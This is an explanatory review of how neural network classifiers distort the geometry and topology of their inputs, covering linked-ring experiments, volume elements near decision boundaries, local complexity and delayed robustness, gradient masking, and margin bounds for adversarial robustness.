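### The linked-rings experiment

Beshkov and colleagues trained a network with four tanh layers of 20 neurons to tell two linked rings apart. Training ran for 10,000 epochs, using all the points at every step. They compared cross-entropy alone with cross-entropy plus a term penalising changes to within-class distances, then plotted the distances between points of the same ring in the last hidden layer.

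When points are spread evenly around a ring, two thirds of pairs are more than one radius apart, and the histogram of distances rises all the way to the diameter. With the extra term, the network preserved these distances almost perfectly. With cross-entropy alone, the histogram had roughly the opposite shape, with a peak at very short distances and a rapid fall-off that was visible even on a logarithmic scale.

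In the paper's pictures of the last layer, the rings appear to have lost their structure after training with cross-entropy alone. Beshkov and colleagues made these pictures with UMAP, which arranges points on a page mainly by preserving which points are near each other. They warn that UMAP can exaggerate distances. It can also make a continuous ring look broken if the network has stretched part of it so much that neighbouring samples end up far apart. The histograms are better evidence because they come from the 20-dimensional representation itself.

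But the histograms show only that the distances changed. The rings almost certainly stayed whole, because a tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix can't glue points together. Olah's reasoning in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* also covers a first layer that goes from 3 inputs to 20 neurons, as long as its weights don't flatten any input direction. Matrices that fail these conditions are exceptional, so each ring was still a closed loop in the last hidden layer unless training happened to produce such a matrix or rounding merged some points. The claim by Beshkov and colleagues that cross-entropy networks "perform non-homeomorphic mappings" therefore doesn't follow from this experiment.

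A map can severely distort distances without folding, gluing or cutting. For example, tanh(100x) is smooth and one-to-one, but it moves the points −0.01 and 0.01 from 0.02 apart to 1.52 apart, and the points 0.05 and 1 from 0.95 apart to less than 0.0001 apart. The absolute value |x| folds the line in half and glues −1 to 1, but never makes any distance longer. If we care about small perturbations, tanh(100x) is more dangerous, although only |x| changes the shape.

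Folding becomes steep when a network repeats it and stretches the result back to full size each time. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, build networks in which each layer folds the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and stretches every part over the whole interval. With two parts per layer, ten layers produce 1,024 parts, each stretched by a factor of 1,024. They use this construction to prove that deep ReLU networks can form exponentially more pieces and holes than shallow ones of similar size. The proof shows what a network can represent, but training may find something very different.

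### Do classifiers have to break the shape?

A final linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If two rings are on opposite sides of it, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number must be 0. A network that classifies linked rings perfectly therefore has to unlink them.

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that a plain network with three neurons per layer can't do this, however deep it is, if it uses ReLU, tanh or any other activation that only ever rises or stays level. The proof goes through the possible steps:

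- An invertible weight matrix preserves the linking number, apart from its sign.
- The activation never reverses the order of two numbers. If every point slides in a straight line from its old position to its new one, no two points meet along the way. The rings either stay linked or touch at the end.
- A weight matrix that isn't invertible flattens the space into a plane or less, and the flattened images of linked rings always cross.

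Once the rings share a point, no later layer can separate them. Yang (2025) proves the same result in a different way in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, by treating the activation as the end of a continuous flow.

Ren and Lim tested this on thickened linked rings, with 30 training runs at each depth. The best ReLU network reached 92.8% accuracy. With skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the best run reached 100% at every depth from three to eight. Skip connections make folding possible because x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|. Some networks with GELU, an activation that dips below zero before rising, also reached 100%.

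These results weaken the link between Betti numbers and classification. The three-neuron ReLU networks can lower Betti numbers by merging pieces and filling holes, but they still can't separate the rings. Networks also don't need to simplify the shape of each class, since a linear classifier can separate two intact rings if they lie on opposite sides of its boundary.

A fourth neuron is enough to remove the obstacle. Beshkov and colleagues point out that the rings come apart if one of them moves in the direction of a fourth dimension, and we can work out how little distortion this requires. Let ring A be a horizontal circle of radius 1 around the origin, and ring B a vertical circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 0, 0), so that each passes through the other's centre. The shortest distance between them is 1. Now keep the three original coordinates and add a fourth, equal to the distance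 from ring A but capped at 1:

$$f(x) = \big(x,\ \min(1,\, d(x, A))\big).$$

The new coordinate is 0 on A and 1 on B, so a flat boundary at ½ separates them. Distances within each ring stay the same, and no distance grows by a factor of more than √2 ≈ 1.41. No perturbation shorter than ½ changes the label, which is the best any classifier can do for two rings that are 1 apart.

A wide enough network can approximate this function as closely as we like. Beshkov and colleagues trained networks with 20 neurons per layer, and with the distance-preserving term these found a solution of this kind. With cross-entropy alone, the same architecture squeezed the rings. The task didn't require squeezing them, so the distortion must come from the loss and the training, as the previous section suggests.

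A network without spare width can take what Olah calls an "easy way out", pulling the tangled classes apart anyway and stretching the parts that are still caught as thin as possible. It then classifies most points correctly, but its derivatives are very large in the stretched regions, which Olah connects to adversarial examples. This is probably the best version of the argument that tangled shapes make networks fragile. It applies to plain, narrow networks, while many modern image classifiers have skip connections and can fold.

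### Are the classes in real images linked?

We don't know the true shape of the set of all cat photographs, so we can't say whether it is linked with the set of all dog photographs. Ren and Lim looked for indirect evidence in CIFAR-10 by reducing the images to three dimensions, joining nearby images of the same class into loops, and checking whether loops from different classes were linked. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of 11 runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of the runs, but frogs and ships in 18%.

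They then trained networks without skip connections, with no layer wider than the 3,072 numbers in an image. On deer and dogs, every activation that can fold did better than every one that can't, and the best folding activation beat the best non-folding one by 1.2 percentage points. On frogs and ships the gap was only 0.1 points. When they added skip connections, the advantage disappeared, as their theory predicts. Class pairs that were linked more consistently were also harder for networks to tell apart, with a correlation of about 0.48.

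Ren and Lim describe this evidence as correlational. Reducing 3,072 dimensions to three can create links that don't exist in the original space. Classes that look alike, such as deer and dogs, would also probably overlap more in three dimensions and be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to topology. Even if the links are real, a gap of about one percentage point suggests that they are a minor obstacle for networks of this size.

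## How the map stretches and flattens around data points and decision boundaries

Betti numbers and linking numbers are by design independent of distance, so they can't measure how much a network stretches the space around a particular photograph. Derivatives can, and they also show where the map is steep.

### Stretching at a single point

Suppose a layer with two neurons sends the input (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, 0.1x₂). A step of 0.01 along the first input moves the representation by 0.03, while the same step along the second moves it by only 0.001. The Jacobian J lists the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input, and the **pullback metric** is

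$$g(x) = J(x)^\top J(x).$$

For any tiny input step v, it gives the squared distance that the representation Φ moves:

$$\|\Phi(x+v) - \Phi(x)\|^2 \approx v^\top g(x)\, v.$$

In the example, g has 9 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square roots of its eigenvalues, 3 and 0.1, are the map's stretch factors at that point. The local Lipschitz constant approaches the largest stretch factor as the neighbourhood shrinks. For a smooth isometry, all stretch factors are 1 everywhere.

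The **volume element** is √(det g), the product of the stretch factors. Here it is 0.3, so a small square of inputs becomes a rectangle with 30% of the area. If a layer has fewer neurons than the input has numbers, some stretch factors must be zero, which makes the product zero. ResNet-34, a standard image network, turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 512, so at least 2,560 factors are zero. In such cases, researchers multiply only the non-zero factors.

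Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a network with three tanh neurons to label the upper half of a circle +1 and the lower half −1. The only input is an angle, so the metric at each angle is a single number, the squared speed at which the representation moves as the angle changes. After training, the representation moved fastest around the angles where the label changes. The untrained network had no such pattern.

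A single neuron with feature tanh(kx) shows the same effect when the cats are near x = −1 and the dogs are near x = +1. The feature's slope, which is also its volume element, is k(1 − tanh²(kx)). The weight k tends to grow during training because larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss.

| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the features of 0.8 and 1.2 (two dogs) | 0.17 | 0.0007 |
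| Distance between the features of −0.1 and 0.1 (either side of the boundary) | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Slope at x = 1 | 0.42 | 0.0009 |
| Slope at x = 0 | 1 | 5 |

At k = 5, the map shrinks the distance between the two dogs by a factor of about 600 and stretches the distance across the boundary by a factor of almost five. But the boundary is at 0 for both values of k, so a dog at 1 keeps its label under any change smaller than 1, however steep the map is at 0.

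### Volume elements between pairs of images

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, tested whether ordinary training produces this pattern in larger networks. The idea comes from Amari and Wu's work on support vector machines, beginning in 1999. These machines classify inputs by comparing them with a few stored examples near the boundary. Amari and Wu magnified the space around those examples by hand, which could improve accuracy on small tasks.

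Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the volume element depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Before training, the volume element in such a network is therefore unrelated to the classes, unless that distance defines them.

They then trained networks with 5, 20 and 250 hidden neurons to separate points on the two sides of a sine curve. Before training, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the curve. Afterwards, the volume element was largest near the crests of the boundary. The smallest network could not trace the curve well, while the largest had a clear ridge in the volume element close to the whole boundary.

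For handwritten digits, they used a network with one hidden layer and over 95% accuracy. They gradually blended an image of a 7 into an image of a 6 and computed the volume element at each step. By the end of training, the volume element was small at the two real images and large near the middle, roughly where the prediction changed. In the plane through images of a 7, a 6 and a 1, it was large near the centre, where several boundaries meet.

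The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-34 with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. It showed up on lines and planes between images such as a horse, a frog and a car, and grew stronger in later blocks. This network used GELU activations, so it is differentiable everywhere. A ReLU version gave similar results, although its volume element is constant within each linear region and jumps between regions.

The networks also magnified areas around misplaced boundaries, but not areas between three correctly classified images of the same class. The steep parts of the map therefore follow the network's own boundaries, whether or not these match the true ones.

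Some magnification at decision boundaries is unavoidable. The output probabilities have to change somewhere between a horse and a frog, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that a metric computed from a correct classifier's outputs must, in a sense, magnify boundaries. A hidden layer doesn't have to magnify them, because the final classifier could amplify a gentle change, so the magnification in hidden layers is an empirical finding about training.

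Training without cross-entropy can also stretch the map near decision boundaries. Barlow Twins trains a network without labels by making its outputs for two altered copies of an image agree. A ResNet-34 trained this way magnified areas near the boundaries of a linear classifier fitted afterwards. SimCLR, another method that uses no labels, gave no clear pattern. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect this is because SimCLR normalises its representations, which may make Euclidean distance the wrong measure.

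The main limitation is that they examined only lines and planes in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel also produces unrealistic images. As a partial check, they used ambiguous digits from a generative model and found that volume elements were larger on average at these digits than at clean test digits. They leave open whether magnification helps a classifier, and note that a network could overfit its geometry and become too sensitive to small changes.

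The volume element also doesn't show how stretching differs between directions. Suppose all 512 non-zero stretch factors at an image are 0.9, so their product is about 10⁻²³. If one factor rises to 100 and the other 511 drop to 0.89, the product falls, although the network now stretches one direction a hundredfold. An attacker needs only that one direction, so a small volume element at a training image doesn't rule out a steep direction. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that the computation required limited how far they could study measures that depend on direction.

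### Linear regions that move away from the data

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measured something different: how often the slope changes near an image. The edges of a ReLU network's linear regions are the places where some neuron switches on or off. **Local complexity** counts the edges close to an image:

1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions and step a distance r = 0.005 forwards and backwards along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
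2. Pass the 50 points through the network layer by layer.
3. In each layer, count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others.
4. Add up the counts.

For a neuron with one input that switches on at 0.3, the neighbourhood of 0.301 runs from 0.296 to 0.306. This range includes 0.3, so the neuron adds 1 to the count. At an input of 1, the neighbourhood doesn't include 0.3, so the neuron adds nothing. The method is approximate because the layers distort the cloud of points, but Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for radii up to 0.014. On a small network, the count followed the same trend during training as an exact count of the regions.

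Local complexity does not measure steepness. The function 100x has no edges, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet it stretches every distance by a factor of 100.

During training, local complexity usually fell, rose and then fell again. The rise generally continued until the network fitted its training data. The second fall came much later, as the edges moved away from the training and test images and gathered around the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this **region migration**. Late in one network's training, they compared equal-area slices of its input space. Two slices near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

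The same networks became harder to attack around that time. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to classify PGD-perturbed test images correctly after about 10,000 training steps, well after its accuracy on clean images had levelled off. After about 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on perturbed images as on clean ones. Humayun and colleagues named this **delayed robustness**. They also observed it in a fully connected network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, in convolutional networks, and in a small character-level language model trained on Shakespeare. They tested perturbation limits from 0.03 to 0.20 per pixel, using 100 PGD steps for the digits and ten elsewhere. They do not know why the migration happens so late.

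This ResNet18 lacked batch normalisation, a common component that shifts and rescales each neuron's input using averages over the current batch of images. If a neuron's inputs for four images are 10, 12, 14 and 16, ReLU leaves them all unchanged. Subtracting the average turns them into −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the neuron's switching point now lies in the middle of the data. Balestriero and Baraniuk had already proved that batch normalisation moves the edges of the regions as close to the training data as possible. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network, local complexity rose and delayed robustness did not appear. Local complexity kept rising in a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet photograph collection.

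Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, so these results may not apply to them. Batch normalisation may also explain why Su and colleagues found no robustness in their ResNet18 after 400 epochs, although the difference in training recipes could matter too.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced the late fall in local complexity and the accompanying rise in adversarial accuracy on handwritten digits. They tried to explain the connection through **total variation**, which they define as the average size of the output's gradient at the data. They proved an upper bound on total variation that depends on local complexity and on how strongly the later layers can stretch distances.

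When the initial weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and total variation fell together, as the theory suggests. At the usual size, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute these increases to growing Lipschitz constants in the later layers, and accept that their theory doesn't fully describe training.

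A steeper network can be more robust if its scores grow faster than its slope. If the correct class's score leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the label. If the lead grows to 20 and the slope to 20, the safe distance doubles to 1, even though the slope is five times as large. The slope at the data therefore means little unless we compare it with the lead.

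### Does the late robustness survive stronger attacks?

Long training can leave PGD without a useful gradient, because the gradient depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label, which shrinks as the scores grow. If the correct class's score is 110 higher than every other class's score, each wrong class has a probability below e⁻¹¹⁰. That is too small for single-precision arithmetic to store, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. This failure, called **gradient masking**, makes a network look robust when it may not be.

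Flatness around data points has misled researchers before. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) re-examined a claim that networks with saturated neurons resist attacks. In the saturated network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same problem in conventionally trained networks. They attacked a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) per pixel, and the network still classified 6.26% of the images correctly. They then attacked those images again, steering each one towards its second most likely class, which keeps the loss large and the gradient usable. This reduced accuracy to 0.10%.

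An attack with too few steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with excessive weight decay, and it kept 7.11% accuracy against a five-step attack but less than 0.1% against a hundred-step attack.

Delayed robustness appears when the loss is tiny, so gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation. Patel and Montúfar themselves note that small gradients make PGD less effective. In one experiment, Humayun and colleagues found that robustness to AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, also rose late in training. One of the four, Square, uses random search instead of gradients, and another uses a loss that doesn't vanish as the scores grow.

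Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated this test more widely to rule out gradient masking. They used AutoAttack on a fully connected network with skip connections, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, two Vision Transformers (image networks with a design borrowed from language models) and several language models. Robustness increased late in training in all the image networks. In the language models, they attacked the vectors that represent words or characters and left out the Square attack. Adversarial accuracy rose there too, though relatively early in the Pythia models. The transformers kept their own form of normalisation, which rescales each input separately, and their robustness still increased.

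The late gain therefore seems real but much smaller than the PGD results suggest. On colour photographs, Fahradyan and colleagues used a limit of 0.0025 per pixel, about a twelfth of the usual 0.031. Even so, in a separate test of one trained Vision Transformer, the attack changed about 60% of the predictions. Their gradient attacks also took only ten steps each, and the weight decay result suggests that may be too few for some networks. The late robustness at 0.03 and above on CIFAR-10 is far more doubtful, because the evidence for it comes mainly from ten-step PGD.

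The fully connected networks are also weaker evidence about cross-entropy, because Fahradyan and colleagues trained them with squared error, following Humayun and colleagues' setup. The ResNets and transformers used cross-entropy.

Fahradyan and colleagues explain region migration by **massive activations**, a few entries in a representation that grow far larger than the rest. A neuron with weights w and constant b switches on or off where w·h + b = 0, and a representation h is a distance |w·h + b|/‖w‖ from that switching boundary. With weights (1, 1) and no constant, the representation (1, −0.9) is only 0.07 from the boundary, but (100, −0.9) is about 70 away, so a small perturbation can't switch the neuron. Skip connections carry the large entry through the later layers, where it has the same effect. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this for fully connected ReLU networks with skip connections,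 provided that the large entry dominates the representation and the weights don't cancel it.

To test the explanation, they set the four largest activations of the Vision Transformer to zero. Local complexity rose from 47.6 to 62.0, and the share of predictions that survived the attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Setting four random activations to zero changed very little. But removing the four largest also lowered ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so part of the lost stability may come from damage to the network.

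### How close is "near" a data point?

Beshkov and colleagues expect instability near where the map breaks the metric structure. In the experiments above, the map is steep around decision boundaries and flat at the images. Whether this makes a network fragile depends on how far the images are from the nearest boundary, and flatness at the images does not determine that distance.

In the tanh example, suppose we replace the feature with tanh(100(x − 0.9)), which puts the boundary at 0.9. The slope at a dog at x = 1 is now below one millionth, about a thousand times smaller than before. Yet a change of just over 0.1 turns the dog into a cat, where the earlier feature needed a change of 1. Any measurement of the slope at the dog, or within 0.03 of it, would make the new feature look safer.

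For real images, the difference in scale is much larger. Local complexity is measured within a Euclidean radius of 0.005. An attack that can change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.031 can move the image by 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.7, more than 300 times as far. The network could be linear within the small radius and still have a boundary within the attacker's reach.

How far a photograph must move to cross a decision boundary depends on the direction. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.5 from a photograph in Euclidean distance, and the shortest path to it changes all 3,072 of the photograph's numbers by equal amounts, some up and some down. Changing each number by about 0.009 along that path is enough to reach the boundary. If we instead raise or lower each number at random by the same amount, the photograph moves just as far in total, but typically only about 0.009 towards or away from the boundary.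 Random noise would have to be roughly 55 times larger to have a similar effect.

Tests with random noise can therefore miss a nearby boundary. *GrokAlign* (2025) links the onset of delayed robustness to the alignment of the network's Jacobians, and makes robustness appear sooner by encouraging that alignment during training. However, its test on a synthetic task used Gaussian noise, so it gives little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can choose the direction of the perturbation.

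Lines between images have a similar problem. The line from a horse to a frog crosses a boundary, but the closest boundary to the horse may lie in a direction that leads to no recognisable image. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this is common. Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels are well separated in that dataset, but a network's boundaries can run much closer to the images. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a wide ResNet that classified 91.65% of clean images correctly, about the same as the ResNet-34 in the volume-element experiments. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.02% with changes of at most 0.016 per pixel, so almost every image it had classified correctly had a boundary within that distance.

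High-dimensional geometry is one reason a decision boundary can lie close to most data points. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, more than 99% of the surface lies within 0.05 of any given plane through the centre. A nearly flat boundary through the middle of the data will therefore be close to most points, unless training pushes it away. *Feature Averaging* (2024) summarises several proofs that use this kind of argument for networks with random weights, which behave almost linearly. It also describes the dimpled manifold hypothesis of Shamir and colleagues, according to which training first finds a simple boundary close to most of the training points.

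A nearby decision boundary also sets a minimum for how steeply the correct class's lead must fall on average between the image and the boundary. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 and an attack of 0.016 per pixel changes the predicted class. The attack moves the image at most about 0.87 in Euclidean distance, so the lead must shrink by an average of more than 5.7 per unit of distance. The slope at the image can still be close to zero if all of the change happens in a narrow strip further along the path.

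## Does distorted distance cause adversarial vulnerability?

If a decision boundary lies close to a photograph, the network's scores must change steeply on the way there. It doesn't follow that distorted distances put the boundary there. Beshkov and colleagues get from distances to robustness in four steps:

1. A map that preserves distances has a Lipschitz constant of 1.
2. A map with a small Lipschitz constant has small derivatives.
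3. Small derivatives keep the gradient of the loss with respect to the input small.
4. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD rely on that gradient, so they become weaker.

The argument that a cross-entropy network is vulnerable to adversarial examples because it distorts distances leaves out the margin, which is the winning score's lead over the others. Even if the scores change steeply with the input, a large enough margin can keep a small perturbation from changing the prediction.

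### The margin bound

Let $m_c(x) = z_y(x) - z_c(x)$ be the lead of the correct class y over class c. The network classifies x correctly as long as every lead is positive. Suppose that within a distance R of x, the lead over class c changes by at most $K_c$ per unit of distance. Then for any perturbation δ shorter than R,

$$m_c(x+\delta) \ \ge\ m_c(x) - K_c\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below $m_c(x)/K_c$, so no perturbation shorter than both R and the smallest of these ratios can change the prediction. The constant $K_c$ only has to hold within distance R of x, so a steep strip further away doesn't affect this guarantee. This is why the halfway classifier in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* is robust at both images.

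We can split the ratio into a part for the hidden layers and a part for the final classifier. The lead is $(w_y - w_c)\cdot\Phi(x)$ plus a constant, where Φ maps the input to the penultimate layer. If Φ stretches distances near x by at most L, then $K_c$ is at most $L\,\|w_y - w_c\|$, and the safe distance is at least

$$\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{m_c(x)}{\|w_y - w_c\|}.$$

The second factor is the distance from the representation to the flat boundary between classes y and c. A network can therefore become more robust by stretching less or by placing its representations further from the boundary.

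*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) applies the bound to networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For these networks, moving the input by one unit of Euclidean distance shrinks the gap between two scores by at most √2. If the top score leads every other score by 0.5, no change to the input smaller than about 0.35 can alter the prediction. This guarantee can be computed from the scores alone, whereas computing exactly how many images withstand an attack is NP-hard in general.

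### What preserved distances leave open

Beshkov and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant L but do not address the distance to the decision boundary. A small L is not enough for robustness. An isometry has L = 1, halving every distance gives L = ½, and sending every input to a single point gives L = 0, but a network that did this could not tell cats from dogs.

When representations collapse within a class but the class averages stay far apart, the guaranteed distance increases because L is small around each image. Collapse alone therefore does not make the network unstable.

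The proposition about isometries also doesn't apply directly to the networks that Beshkov and colleagues train. It covers maps that preserve all distances, but their training penalty covers only pairs from the same class. The map that sent 0, 1, 3 and 4 to 0, 1, 13 and 14 preserved every distance within each class but had a slope of 6 between the classes. That slope could have been 600 without changing any distance within a class.

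Even within a class, the penalty constrains the map only at the sampled points. For example, the map x + sin(2πx) leaves whole numbers unchanged, so it preserves every distance between the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4. Yet its slope at each of them is 1 + 2π, or about 7.3. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than the 0.031 per pixel that an attacker may change, so a penalty on the distances between photographs does not constrain how the map varies at the smaller scale.

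It also leaves some directions unconstrained. If all the cats lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, the map from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 100x_2)$ preserves every distance between cats but stretches any step perpendicular to the line a hundredfold, and an attacker can move an input in that direction.

The last step of the argument has another problem, because gradient size alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of (0.3, −0.02, 0.001) and (0.003, −0.0002, 0.00001) produce the same perturbation. PGD in the maximum norm usually takes the sign as well. With the smaller gradient, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.00032 instead of 0.032, but the label flips only if the perturbation eliminates the correct class's lead. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 shrinks every lead and its slope a hundredfold, so every decision boundary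 stays where it was.

Beshkov and colleagues' derivation also includes the isometry penalty in the gradient that the attack follows. An attacker who wants a wrong label has no reason to include the penalty, because increasing the distance error doesn't by itself change the prediction.

### How steep are ordinary networks near real images?

Beshkov and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant of ordinary networks is unknown, and this caveat also affects their own results. If these networks were steep only at a few breaking points, the improvement in robustness they measured would need a different explanation.

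Yang and colleagues had already measured something close to the missing quantity. For each test image, they searched among perturbations of at most 0.031 per pixel for the one with the largest ratio of total absolute change in the scores to perturbation size. They then averaged the resulting ratios over the test images. The table gives their figures for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same limit. Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the loss gradient, locally linear regularisation penalises departures of the loss from a straight line, and TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy.

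| Training method | Local steepness | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES (strongest setting) | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

At a steepness of 425.7, a perturbation of 0.031 can move the scores by a total of about 13, compared with only about 0.8 at a steepness of 26.2. Ordinary networks are therefore steep within the range of perturbations an attacker can use, which rules out the benign possibility that Beshkov and colleagues raised, at least for this kind of network.

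The table is weaker evidence that steepness causes the fragility. A nearby boundary already implies steep scores, so part of the high figure for ordinary training just reflects the attack's success. Ordinary training also inflates the scores, which makes the map steeper without moving any boundary. Steepness also matches robustness only loosely, since locally linear regularisation produced a network more than three times as steep as gradient regularisation did, yet slightly more robust.

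The images don't require this steepness, since Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard datasets lie several attack radii apart. They note that their theorem concerns all the images a class could contain, while they measured only the images in the datasets. Still, nearly identical images of cats and dogs must at least be rare enough not to appear in the test sets. Beshkov and colleagues lost accuracy when they weighted distance preservation heavily, and suggest that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness might be necessary. Yang and colleagues argue that well-separated images don't require one.

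They attribute the difficulty to poor generalisation instead. Their adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images, so its robustness often didn't extend to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reaches a similar conclusion and stresses that robustness needs a lot of training data. A penalty on distances between training images could have the same problem.

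### Poor margins in the last layer

The second factor in the margin bound is the distance from the representation to the final classifier's boundary. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argue that cross-entropy makes this distance needlessly small.

The argument starts from a known result about a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, trained by gradient descent on classes that a flat boundary can separate. The direction of (w, b) converges to that of the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b² that gives every point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The boundary with the widest margin comes from minimising ‖w‖² alone under the same condition. Including b² makes a difference when the points lie far from the origin and all have the same value in some coordinate.

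Suppose a cat is at (11, 1) and a dog is at (9, 1). The widest-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, 1 away from each point. It has w = (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² = 101. Another solution, w = (1, −5) and b = −5, also gives the cat a score of 1 and the dog −1, but its total is only 51, so gradient descent heads towards it. Its boundary is tilted and lies only 1/√26 ≈ 0.2 from each point. An attacker can therefore flip the label with about a fifth of the perturbation, mostly by changing the second coordinate, which is the same for both points.

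In general, suppose the training points have the fixed values $\Delta_k$ along some set of perpendicular directions. Nar and colleagues prove that the margin is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}},$$

where γ is the widest possible margin and B is the constant after scaling (−5 in the example). The more directions the data leave unused, the more terms the sum can have. Penultimate layers often leave many unused. In a four-layer network that Nar and colleagues trained to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, the representations occupied just two dimensions after training with momentum. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation, 20 of the 84 dimensions held almost all the variance.

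Neural collapse also produces low-rank representations, but not this poor margin. Under full collapse, the classifier's weights point along the class averages and its boundaries lie halfway between them, as far from each class as possible. In the example, collapse would require weights along (1, 0), not (1, −5). Nar and colleagues' account may therefore describe a network partway through training, or one with very unbalanced representations, but not one that has fully collapsed.

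Their results also show that a wide margin in the last layer isn't enough. They trained with a loss on the differences between representations of opposite classes, which provably gives a linear classifier the widest margin. In a neural network, this loss failed to produce a large margin in input space, and they point out that nothing in it kept the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers small. A version with squared error resisted PGD much better on the planes and horses. They also write that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss", because other common losses can leave the same directions unpenalised.

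### When a flat loss protects and when it doesn't

Some researchers hoped to read robustness from the flatness of the loss, meaning how little it changes when the weights change slightly. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, work out what flatness at the penultimate layer can guarantee. For cross-entropy, they find that the sharpness of the loss at one image is

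$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum measures how unsure the network is. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, but only about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. A very confident network is therefore flat, whether or not its prediction is right.

They then prove that a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2\rho^2}\,\kappa$$

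plus a remainder that grows as L⁶. Here L is again the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers, and ρ is a lower limit on the length of the representations. The bound holds for a network at a minimum of the loss, and Walter and colleagues don't present it as a practically tight guarantee. Flatness in the last layer protects an image only to the extent that the layers below don't stretch distances much. Even as κ approaches zero, the guaranteed radius levels off at a finite value.

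One experiment measured the loss along attack paths on CIFAR-10 after multiplying the final weights of a trained ResNet18 by factors from 0.25 to 50. With larger factors, the loss stayed almost constant over a longer stretch of the path and then rose sharply. Multiplying the weights rescales the scores without changing any prediction, so the distance to the decision boundary stayed the same even though the flat region grew.

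Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness during a stronger attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.031. Sharpness rose quickly, peaked where the prediction changed, and then fell to nearly zero as the image moved deep into the wrong class. They call this flat region of confident mistakes the "Uncanny Valley". It fits the earlier description of a map that is steep at decision boundaries and flat on both sides of them. A flat neighbourhood around a perturbed image therefore does not show that the network has classified it correctly.

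### Fragility without stretching

A network can also be fragile without stretching any distance. Suppose cats cluster around the point whose 3,072 coordinates are all +1, and dogs around the point whose coordinates are all −1. One classifier uses only the first coordinate and predicts "cat" if it is positive. It classifies both centres correctly, but lowering that coordinate by just over 1 at the cat centre changes the prediction to "dog". Another classifier adds up all the coordinates and predicts "cat" if the sum is positive. The smallest change that flips its prediction at the cat centre lowers every coordinate by just over 1, which is a Euclidean distance of about √3072 ≈ 55. No classifier can withstand larger changes at both centres, because they are only about 111 apart.

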